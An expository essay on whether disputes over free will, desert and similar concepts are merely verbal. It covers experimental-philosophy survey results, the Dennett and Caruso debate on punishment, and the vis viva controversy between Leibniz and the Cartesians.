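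| What Jeremy does | Did he act of his own free will? | Is he morally blameworthy or praiseworthy? | Could he have chosen not to do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robs a bank | 16 of 21 (76%) | 15 of 18 (83%) | 14 of 21 (67%) |
| Saves a child | 15 of 22 (68%) | 16 of 18 (89%) | 8 of 21 (38%) |
| Goes jogging | 15 of 19 (79%) | No question | 6 of 14 (43%) |

A second story made the causes more obvious. Fred and Barney are identical twins in a world where genes and environment completely cause everyone's beliefs and values. The selfish Jerksons adopt Fred, and the kindly Kindersons adopt Barney. Each twin later finds a wallet containing $1,000. Fred keeps it and Barney returns it, but each would have done the opposite if he had grown up in the other's home. Of 34 students, 26 (76%) said that both twins acted of their own free will. A smaller share of another group held them responsible, with 60%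 blaming Fred and 64% praising Barney.

Nahmias and colleagues concluded that most people don't see determinism, described in these ways, as a threat to free will. They didn't claim that most people are compatibilists, but they thought that incompatibilists who call compatibilism a "wretched subterfuge", as Kant did, should produce evidence that it departs from common sense. They also said that surveys would shift the burden of proof but not resolve the free will problem.

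The last column of the table is relevant to the consequence argument, which depends on the ordinary meaning of "able". The computer's prediction was equally certain in all three versions, yet most students said that Jeremy could have chosen not to rob the bank, and most said that he couldn't have chosen not to save the child. With groups this small, the difference may be due to chance. If it is real, people's use of "could" depends partly on whether the action was good or bad, and neither van Inwagen nor his opponents have a theory of "able" that implies it should.

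### Universe A and Universe B

In *Moral Responsibility and Determinism* (2007), Nichols and Knobe suspected that people were giving compatibilist answers because stories about wrongdoers arouse their emotions. They asked undergraduates at the University of Utah to imagine two universes. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including John's decision to have French fries at lunch. In Universe B, earlier events completely cause everything except human decisions, so Mary, who also chose French fries, could have chosen something different. Over 90% of the students thought our universe was more like B.

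Some students then judged whether a person in Universe A could be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86% said no. Others read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with his secretary. Of these, 72% said Bill was fully morally responsible. When Nichols and Knobe shortened Bill's story to one sentence, 50% said he could be.

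Knobe points out on Oxford University Press's blog that the two majority answers contradict each other, because Bill can't be responsible if nobody in Universe A is. No student answered both questions, but Nichols and Knobe assigned the questions at random, so the two groups were probably much alike. Since 72% and 86% add up to far more than 100%, probably more than half the students would have given the incompatibilist answer to one question and the compatibilist answer to the other. Many people therefore seem to be inclined both ways, which counts against the idea that the debate persists because some people attach one meaning to the words and some another.

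Nichols and Knobe then tested whether emotion made the difference, or just the story being about a particular person. They compared two men in Universe A, one who rapes a stranger and one who cheats on his taxes. A clear majority said that the rapist could be fully responsible, but most said that the tax cheat could not. In Universe B, most students said that either man could be fully responsible.

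Nichols and Knobe tentatively conclude that people have an incompatibilist theory of responsibility, and that strong emotion stops them from applying it properly. They also consider the reverse, that people normally judge responsibility through their emotions, with little input from their abstract theory. If so, asking people about that theory would be a poor way to learn how they judge responsibility, just as linguists don't find out how people speak by asking them about the principles of syntax.

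Later work has weakened the case that emotion explains the difference. Florian Cova and three co-authors (2012) tested patients with a form of dementia that blunts emotional reactions, and reported that the patients were "still compatibilists". A meta-analysis by Adam Feltz and Cova (2014) found that emotional reactions have little effect on people's beliefs about free will. So the difference between people's answers to the abstract question and to Bill's story is better established than Nichols and Knobe's explanation of it.

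The description of Universe A may also have pushed people towards incompatibilism. It says that John's decision "had to happen", and the students then read that Mary, in Universe B, could have decided differently, which suggests that John couldn't have. Nahmias and colleagues had warned against describing determinism this way, because compatibilists and incompatibilists disagree about whether determinism implies that people couldn't have decided differently. Nichols and Knobe accept that another description might have raised or lowered all the percentages, but reply that the wording can't explain the difference between the answers to the two questions, since both groups read the same description. They are right, but because the wording may have affected the percentages, the 86% on its own isn't good evidence that most people are incompatibilists.

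### Did people understand determinism?

Murray and Nahmias (2012), in *Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions*, argue that many people who give incompatibilist answers have misunderstood determinism. They think it means that what people want, believe and decide has no effect on what they do. Murray and Nahmias call this "bypassing", because the causes of an action would bypass the person's mind. In 3:16 AM's *questioning willusionism*, Nahmias explains the mistake using Oedipus, who was fated to sleep with his mother no matter what he did to avoid it. Determinism doesn't imply this kind of fate, because what happens tomorrow can still depend on what people do today. If James had wanted to take Oxford Street, he would have taken it, whether or not the past had fixed what he wanted.

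Anyone who thinks that decisions have no effects in Universe A has a good reason to deny that people there are responsible, and a compatibilist would agree that nobody is responsible in a universe where decisions have no effects. So if Murray and Nahmias are right, many of the answers that seemed to support incompatibilism don't support it.

According to The Experimental Philosophy Blog, other researchers have often replicated the bypassing result, but it may show that people are extreme incompatibilists, who think determinism would rule out ordinary human agency as well as responsibility. People think that a computer would work perfectly well in a deterministic universe, and that only human action would be disrupted. They also think that someone there could crave ice cream and give in, but couldn't crave it and resist. If they merely took determinism to mean that nothing inside a thing affects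 what it does, they should expect the computer to fail too. Extreme incompatibilism fits the ice cream example well, though someone could hold that view because they misunderstand determinism.

Compatibilist answers have a similar problem. Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues suspected that people who call Jeremy free tacitly assume that his future is open. In 2020 they reported a study of 1,296 people in the United States, recruited online, in *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics*. Some participants read about the supercomputer, and others read about a universe that repeatedly restarts from the same conditions and always turns out the same way. In some versions, a robot replaced the human.

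The analysis included only people who had correctly identified the story as deterministic. Yet when asked to estimate the chance that the person or robot would do something different, half of those who read about a particular action gave a figure above zero, as did about two-thirds of those who read an abstract version. These people were much more likely to attribute free will. Among those who read about a human being and put the chance at zero, only 39% said he was free, compared with 76% who said so of the bank robber in the original study.

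Compatibilists can object that "chance" is ambiguous. Someone who says there was a chance Jeremy would not rob the bank may mean that he would not have robbed it if circumstances had been different, which is true even if determinism is true. Nadelhoffer and colleagues reply that in this sense there is nearly always a chance of everything, so most people probably did not mean it. They add that the robot also had a chance in this sense, but people attributed less of a chance to the robot.

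Their own analysis also casts doubt on the 39% figure. It suggests that people first judge that Jeremy is free and then infer that he had a chance of acting differently. If so, excluding everyone who said he had that chance removes many people because they thought he was free, which is bound to lower the percentage who call him free among the rest. But this doesn't help compatibilists much, because if people infer from Jeremy's freedom that his future was open, they seem to connect freedom with an open future, as incompatibilists claim.

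The later paper *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism* looked for bypassing, fatalism and imported indeterminism together in two preregistered studies. It found that these misunderstandings were even more widespread than earlier researchers had supposed, and concluded that until experimenters control for them, their results can't show whether ordinary people are compatibilists or incompatibilists.

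Studies in other countries do not favour one side either. Nadelhoffer and colleagues cite two that support incompatibilism and contrast them with a 2019 survey of more than 5,000 people in twenty countries by Ivar Hannikainen and others. Participants in that survey mostly held a wrongdoer responsible even if he was not the ultimate source of his action or could not have acted otherwise. Whether he was the ultimate source mattered more to Americans, Europeans and people in the Middle East than to people in Asia. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to consider free will incompatible with determinism. The dispute has continued since then, and *A Companion to Free Will* (Campbell, Mickelson and White, 2023) includes a chapter in which Cova defends the view that ordinary people are compatibilists.

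Some findings look fairly secure. Most people in these studies think that human decisions are not determined. They judge particular wrongdoers more harshly than their answers to abstract questions would suggest, and many of them misunderstand determinism when they read about it. These findings don't show that "free will" has either a compatibilist or an incompatibilist meaning, and neither Kane nor Lycan can appeal to common sense with much confidence.

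### Learning "free" from examples

Better surveys might show how people use "free will", and Chalmers would say that this tells us something about English. The philosopher Antony Flew thought we could learn much more from usage. He argued in 1955 that, given how people learn the word "free", some actions must be free and determinism can't be a threat to them.

Turner (2013) sets out this paradigm case argument in *(Metasemantically) Securing Free Will*. We learn some words from definitions and others only from examples, as when someone points to a green thing and says that "green" applies to things of that colour. Flew thought we learn "free" from examples. A word learned this way applies to the examples and to whatever is relevantly like them. Suppose James's walk home was one of the examples. If determinism turns out to be true, then the past fixed his walk. But the walk is still one of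 the examples, so "free" still applies to it.

This shows only that we shouldn't stop calling the walk free if determinism turns out to be true. To reach compatibilism, Flew must also assume that people can tell just by looking whether a word learned from examples applies. Nobody can tell by looking whether determinism is true, so on this assumption determinism can't affect whether "free" applies.

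Philosophers have largely abandoned this theory of how words get their meanings, but Turner thinks a similar argument works on a newer theory. He imagines an ideal interpreter who knows everything about how people behave and when they use each word, and who assigns meanings that make people as reasonable and as often right as possible. Because people confidently call many actions free, the interpreter would look for a meaning on which those actions are free, even if the past had fixed them all. But if determinism is false, the interpreter might choose a meaning that only undetermined actions fit, so this isn't an argument for compatibilism. It shows at most that if physicists discovered that determinism is true, their discovery would not give us a reason to think we had never been free.

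The interpreter must also take account of people who say that determinism would rule out freedom. Turner thinks that everyday uses of "free" should outweigh such statements, partly because they come mainly from philosophers. The Utah students' answers are evidence against that reason, since 86% of them said something similar about responsibility, but they said it only because someone had asked them an unusual question. Turner's other reason is that an interpreter should give more weight to confident everyday judgements than to theories, and this may still hold.

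Van Inwagen objected to Flew in 1983 with an example much like Balaguer's Martians. If Martians had controlled all the actions from which we learned the word "free", Flew would have to call those actions free, but we would surely conclude that nobody had ever acted freely.

Hilary Putnam had used Martians to make nearly the opposite point. He said that if the animals we call cats turned out to be robots controlled from Mars, we should conclude that we had been wrong about what cats are like, not that there are no cats. So if van Inwagen is right, "free" differs from "cat", and a defender of Flew has to say how.

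Turner answers with a comparison to solidity. Most people would say that a solid thing has no empty space in it. Yet they kept calling tables solid after physicists told them that tables are mostly empty space, and many philosophers would say they were right. Suppose we discovered that every object is a thin shell around a vacuum, and that whenever anyone cuts one open, a demon instantly covers the cut with a new surface. We would conclude that tables are not solid. But tables were among our examples of solid things, so reasoning like Flew's seems to imply that they would still be solid. If the Martian case refutes every argument of Flew's kind, the demon case should also refute the argument that tables are solid despite what physicists discovered. Turner thinks that both objections fail.

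One explanation for the difference is that people already contrast solid things with hollow ones, and acting freely with being under someone else's control. When Nahmias and colleagues tried out stories in which someone manipulates a person's brain to control his decisions and actions, almost everyone said that he was neither free nor responsible. So if we learned about the demon or the Martians, we would learn that all our examples had been on the wrong side of a distinction we already drew. The surveys were supposed to find out whether people also distinguish free actions from determined ones. Flew's argument can't replace the surveys, because it works only if they come out a certain way.

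### Two conventions of reference

Shaun Nichols has since proposed that "free will" can refer in more than one way, and that both sides may be right. McCormick (2022), in *A Discretionary Case for Preservationism about Free Will*, explains the two conventions Nichols has in mind. On a descriptive convention, a word refers to whatever fits the central things people believe about it, and to nothing if nothing fits. Chemists once believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. Nothing fits their description, so we say there is no phlogiston. On a causal-historical convention, a word refers to the kind of thing people were talking about when they introduced it, even if they were badly wrong about what it was like, as in Putnam's example of cats.

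Nichols thinks that the ordinary conception of free will contains a serious error. People falsely assume that they would know if something had determined their decisions, so they believe that their decisions are undetermined. On the descriptive convention, which Galen Strawson follows, "free will does not exist" may then be true, because nothing fits the conception. On the causal-historical convention the same sentence is false, because "free will" refers to whatever people actually have when they choose, even if it isn't what they thought. Vargas follows this convention when he defends a revised concept of free will. Nichols says that neither man need be mistaken, and that our practical interests can decide which convention we adopt.

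If Nichols is right, Strawson and Vargas are much like James's campers, at least when they argue about whether free will exists. McCormick quotes Nichols as saying that his view somewhat "deflates" the importance of that dispute. But the surveys are of little use for choosing between the conventions. Even if we knew exactly what people believe about free will, we would still have to decide whether the phrase should refer to anything when those beliefs are false.

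The free will sceptic Gregg Caruso accepts much of this but thinks it supports his side. He argues that something went wrong when people first introduced the term, so that it would fail to refer even on the causal-historical convention. A term can fail in this way, and McCormick adds that it may also fail if later speakers lost touch with what the first ones meant, or if the examples turn out to have nothing important in common. She argues that Caruso hasn't shown that "free will" fails, and that Nichols's view, properly understood, gives us a reason to keep the term.

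People who want to give up the term "free will" often worry about harming wrongdoers who don't deserve it, while those who want to keep it are often more concerned about victims. McCormick thinks both concerns are pressing but victims' concerns should come first, so she concludes that we should adopt the convention on which free will exists.

This is a moral argument about how to use a phrase. When people in a dispute like the one between McCormick and Caruso use a word in conflicting ways to press for how it should be used, philosophers call the dispute a metalinguistic negotiation. Caruso could agree with McCormick about everything English speakers say and still think the risk of undeserved punishment matters more. He could also agree that victims come first but deny that they need the term, since a court can stop an offender and make him compensate his victim without claiming that he had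 free will.

Some evidence suggests that less depends on the term "free will" than either side supposes. Psychologists had reported that people who read arguments against free will cheated more and favoured milder punishments. But Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) note that a large replication project failed to reproduce the best-known of these results, from Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler's 2008 study. In four studies of their own, they found that people's moral judgements depended on whether they thought the particular wrongdoer had been able to choose, and not on their general beliefs about free will.

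## Dennett and Caruso on deserved punishment: what remains when the definitions are agreed

The judge sentencing a thief still needs to know whether she may punish him. Caruso, the free will sceptic, and Daniel Dennett, a compatibilist, debated that question in *Just deserts* (2018), a written conversation in the magazine Aeon that they expanded into a book in 2021. Caruso says at the start of the book that they may have more in common than some people think, and they spend much of it trying to find out whether he is right.

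### Two accounts of desert

Dennett thinks of free will as self-control. Normal adults can weigh reasons, change their plans accordingly, and learn to avoid situations in which they tend to behave badly. Babies and people with certain mental disabilities can't. He recommends using "free will" for this ability because it is worth wanting. Tufts Now's *Do We Deserve Our Punishments—and Our Rewards?* (2021) quotes him as saying that free will would not be an interesting idea if it had nothing to do with moral responsibility.

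Dennett thinks determinism is no threat to self-control, because causing something is different from controlling it. In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (2019), he contrasts remote control with ballistic trajectories. Someone flying a drone can watch where it goes and correct its course, but someone who throws a stone can't change its path after letting go. Similarly, the past helped to make James who he was, but nothing in it was monitoring him at the door of the lecture hall and adjusting his choice of street.

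Dennett thinks people who can control themselves can deserve punishment. Suppose a colleague makes you a promise, you rely on it in your own plans, and he breaks it without an excuse. Dennett thinks you are entitled to blame him, because everyone depends on being able to count on other people. Dennett also thinks that adults who can control themselves know others will hold them to account, and tacitly accept this as a condition of their political freedom.

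Dennett compares punishment to penalties in sport. A football referee who sends off a player considers only what the player did, but the rule exists because the game would be worse without it. In his foreword to Dennett and Caruso's book, Pereboom imagines courts that work the same way. The lawyers and judges consider only what the defendant did, although the courts exist because they deter crime. Pereboom thinks it would arguably make sense for these judges to call the penalties deserved.

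He calls this kind of desert non-basic. Basic desert would not depend on the good effects of blame or on any agreement among members of a society. Pereboom illustrates the difference with a case adapted from Kant. A man on a remote island murders everyone else there. He is too full of hatred and rage to reform, he cannot leave, and no one will ever visit. Punishing him would protect nobody, and there is no longer a society whose rules it could uphold. Anyone who thinks he still deserves punishment seems to believe in basic desert.

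Caruso denies that anyone deserves punishment in this sense. He grants that most people have the self-control Dennett describes, but says that the reasons that move them and the dispositions that make them who they are ultimately result from factors beyond their control. In *Just Deserts*, his book with Dennett, he imagines a thirteen-year-old in a country at war, who must either join one of two armed groups and kill for it or stay neutral and watch his family die. Caruso thinks that most people in that position would be capable of murder, and that those of us who aren't murderers have been lucky.

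He therefore wants the state to treat offenders roughly as health authorities treat people with a dangerous infection. It may detain them to protect others, but it must use the least restrictive measures that will work, try to rehabilitate them, and never aim to make them suffer. In the Aeon conversation he adds that crime and ill health have broadly similar social causes, including poverty, which governments should address.

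### Is either of them changing the subject?

After Dennett's opening remarks about control, Caruso asks whether Dennett's notion of desert would justify retributive punishment, which gives wrongdoers what they supposedly deserve in the basic sense. If it wouldn't, Caruso finds it hard to see what they disagree about, since a free will sceptic can accept punishments that do some good. He also doubts that the word "desert" makes sense without its retributive connotations.

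Dennett replies that retributivism is "a hopeless muddle" and that he rejects it too. He gives the example of the promise and says that if this isn't basic desert, "so much the worse for basic desert". He can't see what basic desert is supposed to add. Caruso welcomes the agreement about retribution, but complains that Dennett still defends a backward-looking kind of blame and punishment.

Part of the trouble is that "backward-looking" has two meanings. Blaming your colleague is backward-looking in that you are responding to something he did. But it would be purely backward-looking, in Caruso's sense, only if the broken promise were enough by itself to justify the blame. Dennett doesn't claim that it is, and he cites everybody's interest in being able to rely on promises as part of his justification.

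They have a similar problem with "control". When Caruso says that the way we are is ultimately the result of factors beyond our control, Dennett answers that this is true only of people who never became autonomous. Dennett means that most adults can guide their own conduct, which Caruso accepts. Caruso means that nobody originally made himself the person he is. Dennett accepts that too, and replies "So what?"

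The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in a review of the book, describes a pattern that runs through all of it. Dennett offers an everyday version of a concept, Caruso objects that it isn't the more basic or ultimate version, and Dennett replies that the ultimate version is a chimera that nobody needs. Boudry calls this "disagreeing to agree". If we leave out the phrase "free will" and keep the two kinds of desert apart, as Chalmers would advise, their positions look like this:

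| Question | Dennett | Caruso |
|---|---|---|
| Do people make undetermined choices of the kind libertarians believe in? | No | No |
| Can most adults control their conduct in response to reasons? | Yes | Yes |
| Does anyone deserve punishment in the basic sense? | No | No |
| Does the American criminal justice system need serious reform? | Yes | Yes |
| May a court punish offenders in order to keep a good system of rules in force? | Yes | No, it may only detain them to protect people |
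| Should we go on saying that offenders deserve their penalties? | Yes | No |

### What they would do with a murderer

Pereboom thinks Dennett and Caruso are close on the basics of the free will debate. He notes that they recommend different treatment for criminals, but he isn't sure whether this is because one believes in desert and the other doesn't.

Boudry discusses a thought experiment of Dennett's in which a pill can remove all of a person's criminal tendencies without side effects, and a murderer takes it on the day of his arrest. Caruso accepts that society would then have no reason to lock him up for even a single day. Dennett says that the laws of a society that let him go free would neither command nor deserve respect.

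This is a disagreement about what to do with a particular man, and no definition of "free will" would remove it. But it doesn't show that Dennett believes in basic desert. He can say that people who haven't taken the pill would be more willing to kill if they knew that the pill was the only consequence they faced. To remove this reason, suppose that everyone else has already taken the pill, so that punishing the last murderer would deter nobody and uphold no rule that anyone is tempted to break. Dennett's account then seems to give no reason to punish him. If Dennett still wanted to punish him, he would be relying on basic desert.

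In the original case, they disagree about whether the state may deliberately harm an offender to deter other people. According to Clark's *Responsibility in Question*, Caruso distrusts deterrence because governments have used it to justify draconian sentences and because it could in theory justify punishing the innocent. He doesn't object if detention deters people as a side effect. Dennett thinks punishment has to hurt to deter people. He also asks what quarantining a tax evader would achieve. In his view, the evader belongs in jail for flouting the rules of what Philosophy Now's review of *Just Deserts* calls the Moral Agents Club. Caruso could have inspectors check the evader's accounts every year, but that would do little to discourage anyone else from evading tax.

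Criminologists can investigate some of this by studying how well punishment deters crime. Dennett and Caruso also disagree about how people acquire self-control. Dennett suggests that hardship and injustice helped some offenders, and maybe most, develop it sooner. Clark disputes this, citing psychological research that links childhood trauma and abuse to poor impulse control.

But even if Dennett and Caruso agreed on the evidence, they would have to decide whether it is fair to make one person suffer so that others will keep the rules. Dennett thinks it is fair because the offender knew the rules and could control himself. He admits that luck plays a large part in anyone's life, but says that adults know about luck and can develop skills that make it matter less. Caruso replies that the ability to develop those skills is itself a matter of luck, so it is unfair to harm people for lacking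 them or failing to use them. They understand each other here, and would still disagree if they never used the word "deserve".

Boudry argues that Caruso can't do without desert either. He compares Walter, a peaceful man who killed his wife's lover in a jealous rage and felt remorse at once, with Donald, a sadistic psychopath who hasn't yet murdered anyone but is waiting for an opportunity. If the state may detain people only to protect others, it seems to have a better reason to detain Donald than Walter. Caruso says that the state may detain only people who have committed a crime, and that an innocent person is not a danger to society, but Donald is dangerous even though he hasn't murdered anyone. Caruso could reply that people have a right to liberty until they harm someone, and that losing this right is different from deserving to suffer. This position seems coherent, but he can't base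 it on the comparison with quarantine, since health authorities detain people who have harmed no one.

Boudry also doubts that Caruso could live by his view. He bets that if Dennett had swindled Caruso out of his share of the book's royalties, Caruso would have been as resentful as anyone else. Boudry may well be right, but people can feel resentment without being justified in it.

According to *Response to Daniel Dennett on Free Will Skepticism*, the core disagreement between Dennett and the sceptics concerns manipulation. Suppose neuroscientists secretly arrange a man's brain so that he reasons his way to committing a murder while meeting every condition compatibilists set for responsibility. Sceptics argue that if he doesn't deserve blame, neither does a man led to commit the same murder by ordinary causes beyond his control. Dennett can reply that the neuroscientists, unlike ordinary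 causes, have aims and can adjust what they do to their victim. But a freak accident might have rearranged the first man's brain in exactly the same way, without anyone controlling him.

The argument is meant to show that the man lacks basic desert, but Dennett already thinks that everyone lacks it. To count against Dennett's actual view, the argument would have to show that even non-basic desert is unfair to someone whose character has such a history, and whether it is unfair is again the question about luck.

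### Harris, Dennett and the lost city

Dennett had already had a less friendly argument with the neuroscientist Sam Harris, who calls free will an illusion in his book *Free Will* (2012). In his review, *Reflections on Sam Harris' "Free Will"* (2017, first published in 2014), Dennett says that Harris is "a compatibilist in everything but name" and that their whole disagreement is about who gets to decide how to use the term. People once thought of the sun as a bright thing that goes round the earth. When they learned that it doesn't, they didn't conclude that there is no sun, and Dennett thinks we should treat free will the same way.

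Harris (2014), in *The Marionette's Lament*, replied that Dennett had changed the subject. He compares free will to the sun's journey round the earth, which was an illusion. He also imagines a world where nearly everyone believes in Atlantis, and some philosophers comfort them by saying that Atlantis is real because it is the island of Sicily. Sicily may fit much of what people have believed about Atlantis, he says, but no advanced civilisation disappeared underwater there, and that idea is a large part of why people cared about Atlantis.

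Neither comparison settles the dispute, because each man picked an example that suits his own view. Whether free will is more like the sun or more like Atlantis depends on how much of what people cared about remains once we correct their mistakes.

Harris makes more progress with the word "could". The philosopher J. L. Austin wrote that he missed a short putt he could have holed. Dennett says we find out what a golfer can do by watching him attempt similar putts. We would learn nothing about his ability by rewinding the universe to exactly the same state and seeing him miss again. Harris agrees that Austin was able to hole such putts in general, but adds that, with the universe exactly as it was, he could not have holed that one or tried any harder. Harris thinks people who grasp this will see that it is irrational to hate wrongdoers. Dennett accepts that Austin could not have done otherwise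 in this sense, but thinks this has no bearing on whether anyone is responsible.

Harris also accuses Dennett of thinking that people deserve punishment for reasons that have little to do with its good consequences. This looks like a misreading, because Dennett justifies both punishment and the idea of just deserts by their benefits to society. Harris agrees with Caruso that nobody has free will, but he accepts punishment when it changes behaviour for the better, so he also agrees with Dennett that deterrence can justify it. This suggests an answer to Pereboom's question. Someone can reject Dennett's view of free will and still accept his reason for punishing people, so Caruso must have another reason to object to deterrence.

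### Arguing about what a word should mean

That leaves the last row of the table, on whether to keep the word "deserve". The biologist Jerry Coyne, a free will sceptic, might not think this worth discussing. In *Why do we need free-will compatibilism?* (Why Evolution Is True, 2021), he calls compatibilism "more or less a semantic issue" and wonders why philosophers write long books about it.

David Plunkett and Timothy Sundell gave a general reason in 2013 for taking some disputes of this kind seriously. One of their examples is an argument over whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete. Both sides know how fast he ran and which races he won. Perhaps one side uses "athlete" for any animal that excels at a sport, and the other only for human beings. If so, both are saying something true, but they still disagree about how to use the word, and this matters to them because people honour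 great athletes. Plunkett and Sundell count this as a metalinguistic negotiation, like the one between McCormick and Caruso. People can be engaged in one without noticing that they are arguing about a word.

Neither Dennett nor Caruso wants courts to rely on basic desert. But Dennett would still tell offenders that they deserve their penalties, and Caruso would have us stop saying so. This is a real disagreement about what to do, and Chalmers would say so too, but the two don't disagree about what offenders are like or how they came to commit their crimes.

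One way to decide whether to keep the phrase "just deserts" would be to find out how it affects the people who use it. Clark shares Caruso's worry that the phrase suggests suffering is the point of punishment, so reformers who keep it may encourage the cruelty they oppose. Dennett worries that without a concept of real responsibility, people could not enforce contracts or preserve law and order. Both worries are predictions about behaviour, and experiments by Monroe and colleagues are mild evidence against both, because they found that people's general beliefs about free will hardly affect their moral judgements.

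Another reason Caruso has for defining free will as the control that basic desert requires is that this puts a good number of philosophers on each side of the debate about compatibilism. If "free will" meant ordinary self-control, hardly anyone would argue against compatibilism, because few philosophers think that determinism rules out self-control. This division is useful for organising debates, but it isn't otherwise a reason to adopt the definition. Pereboom points out that the definition also counts anyone who rejects basic desert as denying free will. Since Dennett rejects basic desert, he would be a free will sceptic under this definition.

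A better reason would be that a revised concept can, or can't, serve the purposes of the old one. Vargas's revisionism relies on this idea. In *Building Better Beings* (2013) he separates describing how people think about responsibility from proposing how they ought to. He believes the ordinary concept is partly libertarian and that we have little reason to think people have libertarian powers. He would drop the libertarian part rather than conclude that nobody is responsible, and he would keep praise and blame, because they help people become better at noticing moral considerations and acting on them. On his view, people deserve blame if they have this capacity and break the norms of a practice that develops it. In a coda to the first exchange in *Just Deserts*, Dennett says his own position is revisionist too.

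Caruso can accept Vargas's approach but reject its result. He even quotes Vargas's remark that free will matters because of its role in "widespread and recognized forms of life". Caruso disagrees with Vargas and Dennett about what this role is. For Vargas and Dennett, it is largely to tell us whom to excuse. We blame a colleague who couldn't be bothered to keep his promise, but not one who was unconscious in hospital, and we can still draw this distinction after giving up basic desert. For Caruso, the role is to justify harming people for what they did, and nothing can do that if nobody has basic desert. People have used the concept for both purposes, so neither Dennett, who keeps the first, nor Caruso, who insists on the second, is simply changing the subject.

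### Truth and policy

Someone might object that this turns a question of truth into a question of policy. Whether a murderer deserves to suffer does not depend on whether it is useful to say so, just as whether God exists does not depend on whether belief in God keeps people honest. Harris makes a similar complaint when he says that Dennett's argument against incompatibilism "seems almost entirely political".

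The reply is that we can choose what to mean by "deserve", but once we have, we can't also choose who deserves what. Reserving the word "desert" for the non-basic kind, for example, doesn't show that basic desert doesn't exist. A retributivist who thinks that the murderer on the island ought to suffer disagrees with both Dennett and Caruso, and they would need an argument, not just a definition, to answer him.

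This reply works well for basic desert but less well for the kind Dennett believes in, because he thinks desert is something like money. In his view, asking whether anyone truly deserves a penalty is as confused as asking whether money has true economic value. If he is right, what people deserve depends on which practices they ought to have, so answering the policy question does partly settle whether claims about desert are true.

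Caruso can answer that people who have constructed one practice can construct another. If his public health model turned out to protect people better than punishment does, and burdened everyone less, Dennett would have to admit that nobody deserves punishment even in the non-basic sense. But if punishment worked better, Caruso would probably still think it unfair to make offenders suffer for what was ultimately their bad luck.

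## Four definitional disputes outside philosophy, and how far each was settled

Dennett and Caruso did not settle what "deserve" should mean, and it is unclear what could have. People in other fields have also argued for years over how to define an important word, and some of those arguments have ended. In 1743, five years before Hume's *Enquiry*, the French mathematician Jean d'Alembert dismissed a long quarrel among physicists as a dispute about words, and many historians have credited him with ending it. Astronomers, mathematicians and doctors have since wholly or partly ended similar arguments in other ways.

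### The force of a moving body

In the late seventeenth century, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz and the followers of René Descartes agreed that a moving body carries a force and that the total amount of this force in the world never changes. They disagreed about how to measure it. The Cartesians multiplied the body's size by its speed (mv in modern symbols). Leibniz attacked this measure in a short paper of 1686 and later proposed multiplying by the square of the speed instead (mv²). He called this quantity *vis viva*, or living force.

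The table compares a 1 kg ball moving at 2 metres per second with a 2 kg ball moving at 1 metre per second. Its last two rows assume that a steady force of one newton slows each ball to a stop.

| | 1 kg at 2 m/s | 2 kg at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| mv | 2 | 2 |
| mv² | 4 | 2 |
| Time the ball takes to stop | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Distance it travels before stopping | 2 metres | 1 metre |

Descartes would have said that the balls have equal force, and Leibniz that the lighter one has twice as much. Each measure corresponds to something we can observe. The balls take the same time to stop, but the lighter one travels twice as far. In modern terms, mv equals the slowing force multiplied by the stopping time, and half of mv² equals that force multiplied by the stopping distance.

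Shimony's *Leibniz and the vis viva controversy* sets out Leibniz's argument of 1686, which starts from two assumptions Leibniz expected Cartesians to accept. A falling body acquires just enough force to raise it back to where it started, and raising one pound by four yards takes the same force as raising four pounds by one yard. So a one-pound body that has fallen four yards has the same force as a four-pound body that has fallen one yard. But by Galileo's law of falling bodies, the first moves only twice as fast as the second, so its mv is half as large even though its force is the same. The two bodies do have equal mv².

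The Cartesian Abbé Catelan replied that Leibniz had ignored time, since the lighter body takes twice as long to rise. Others took up this objection and challenged Leibniz's supporters to find a case in which doubling a body's speed quadruples its effect in the same time. Émilie Du Châtelet offered one in *Foundations of Physics* (1740). A ball of mass 1 and speed 2 strikes two balls, each of mass 2, at the same moment. The first ball stops, and the other two move off at speed 1, each at 60 degrees to the first ball's path. Each has a force of 2, whether measured by mv or mv², because its speed is 1. The first ball has therefore transferred a force of 4 all at once, which is its mv² and twice its mv.

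This refutes anyone who adds up mv while ignoring direction, as Descartes did. But someone who takes direction into account can answer that each of the struck balls carries only half its motion along the first ball's original path, so the total in that direction is still 2. Both quantities stay the same in this collision, and each side could go on calling its own quantity "force". Du Châtelet remarked that living force might be the only point in physics that some people still disputed while accepting the experiments that proved it.

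*Les forces vives de la formation de l'esprit scientifique* (Le Ru, 2021) quotes d'Alembert's claim that if two mathematicians on opposite sides of the dispute over "force" solved the same problem in mechanics correctly, their solutions would always agree. He wanted to use "force" only for a body's observable effect in overcoming or resisting obstacles, and saw no harm in measuring this effect differently in different situations. He thought the rest of the dispute was either futile metaphysics or a dispute about words, which was even less worthy of philosophers. The nineteenth-century historian William Whewell agreed that it was "a mere question of words".

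More recent historians doubt this. Descartes had made a false claim about the world, that the total of mv without direction never changes. By 1669 the physicist Christiaan Huygens had shown that collisions can increase or reduce this total. Shimony quotes a letter of 1698 in which the philosopher Nicolas Malebranche, who had defended Descartes's principle for years, told Leibniz that he could not reconcile it with experience. Malebranche was responding to evidence, not merely adopting a new use of the word "force".

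Living force also had a problem that no definition could solve. If the two balls in the table are made of soft clay and collide head-on, they stop. Their motions were equal and opposite, so the total of mv, counting direction, is zero before and after. But the total of mv² falls from 6 to zero. *The vis viva dispute* (Smith 2006) lists this apparent loss among the reasons the controversy lasted so long, along with the meaning of "force". Leibniz answered that the force had passed into the small parts of the bodies. He was roughly right, since the collision heats the clay, but he did not make the connection with heat.

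Shimony's main objection to d'Alembert, who held that both measures were legitimate, is that Leibniz had accepted both mv and mv² half a century earlier. In essays written in the 1690s but not published until the nineteenth century, Leibniz says that the total of mv stays constant if we take direction into account, and so does the total of mv². He thought mv² was more fundamental for metaphysical reasons. Opposite motions can cancel out, so a world that preserved only mv might run down and need God to restart it, which would make it unworthy of its creator. Living force (mv²) can't cancel out because it is never negative.

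Le Ru likewise thinks the quarrel was about which principles of mechanics are basic and which follow from others. D'Alembert was not neutral about this, because he wanted to derive the constancy of living force from a principle of his own.

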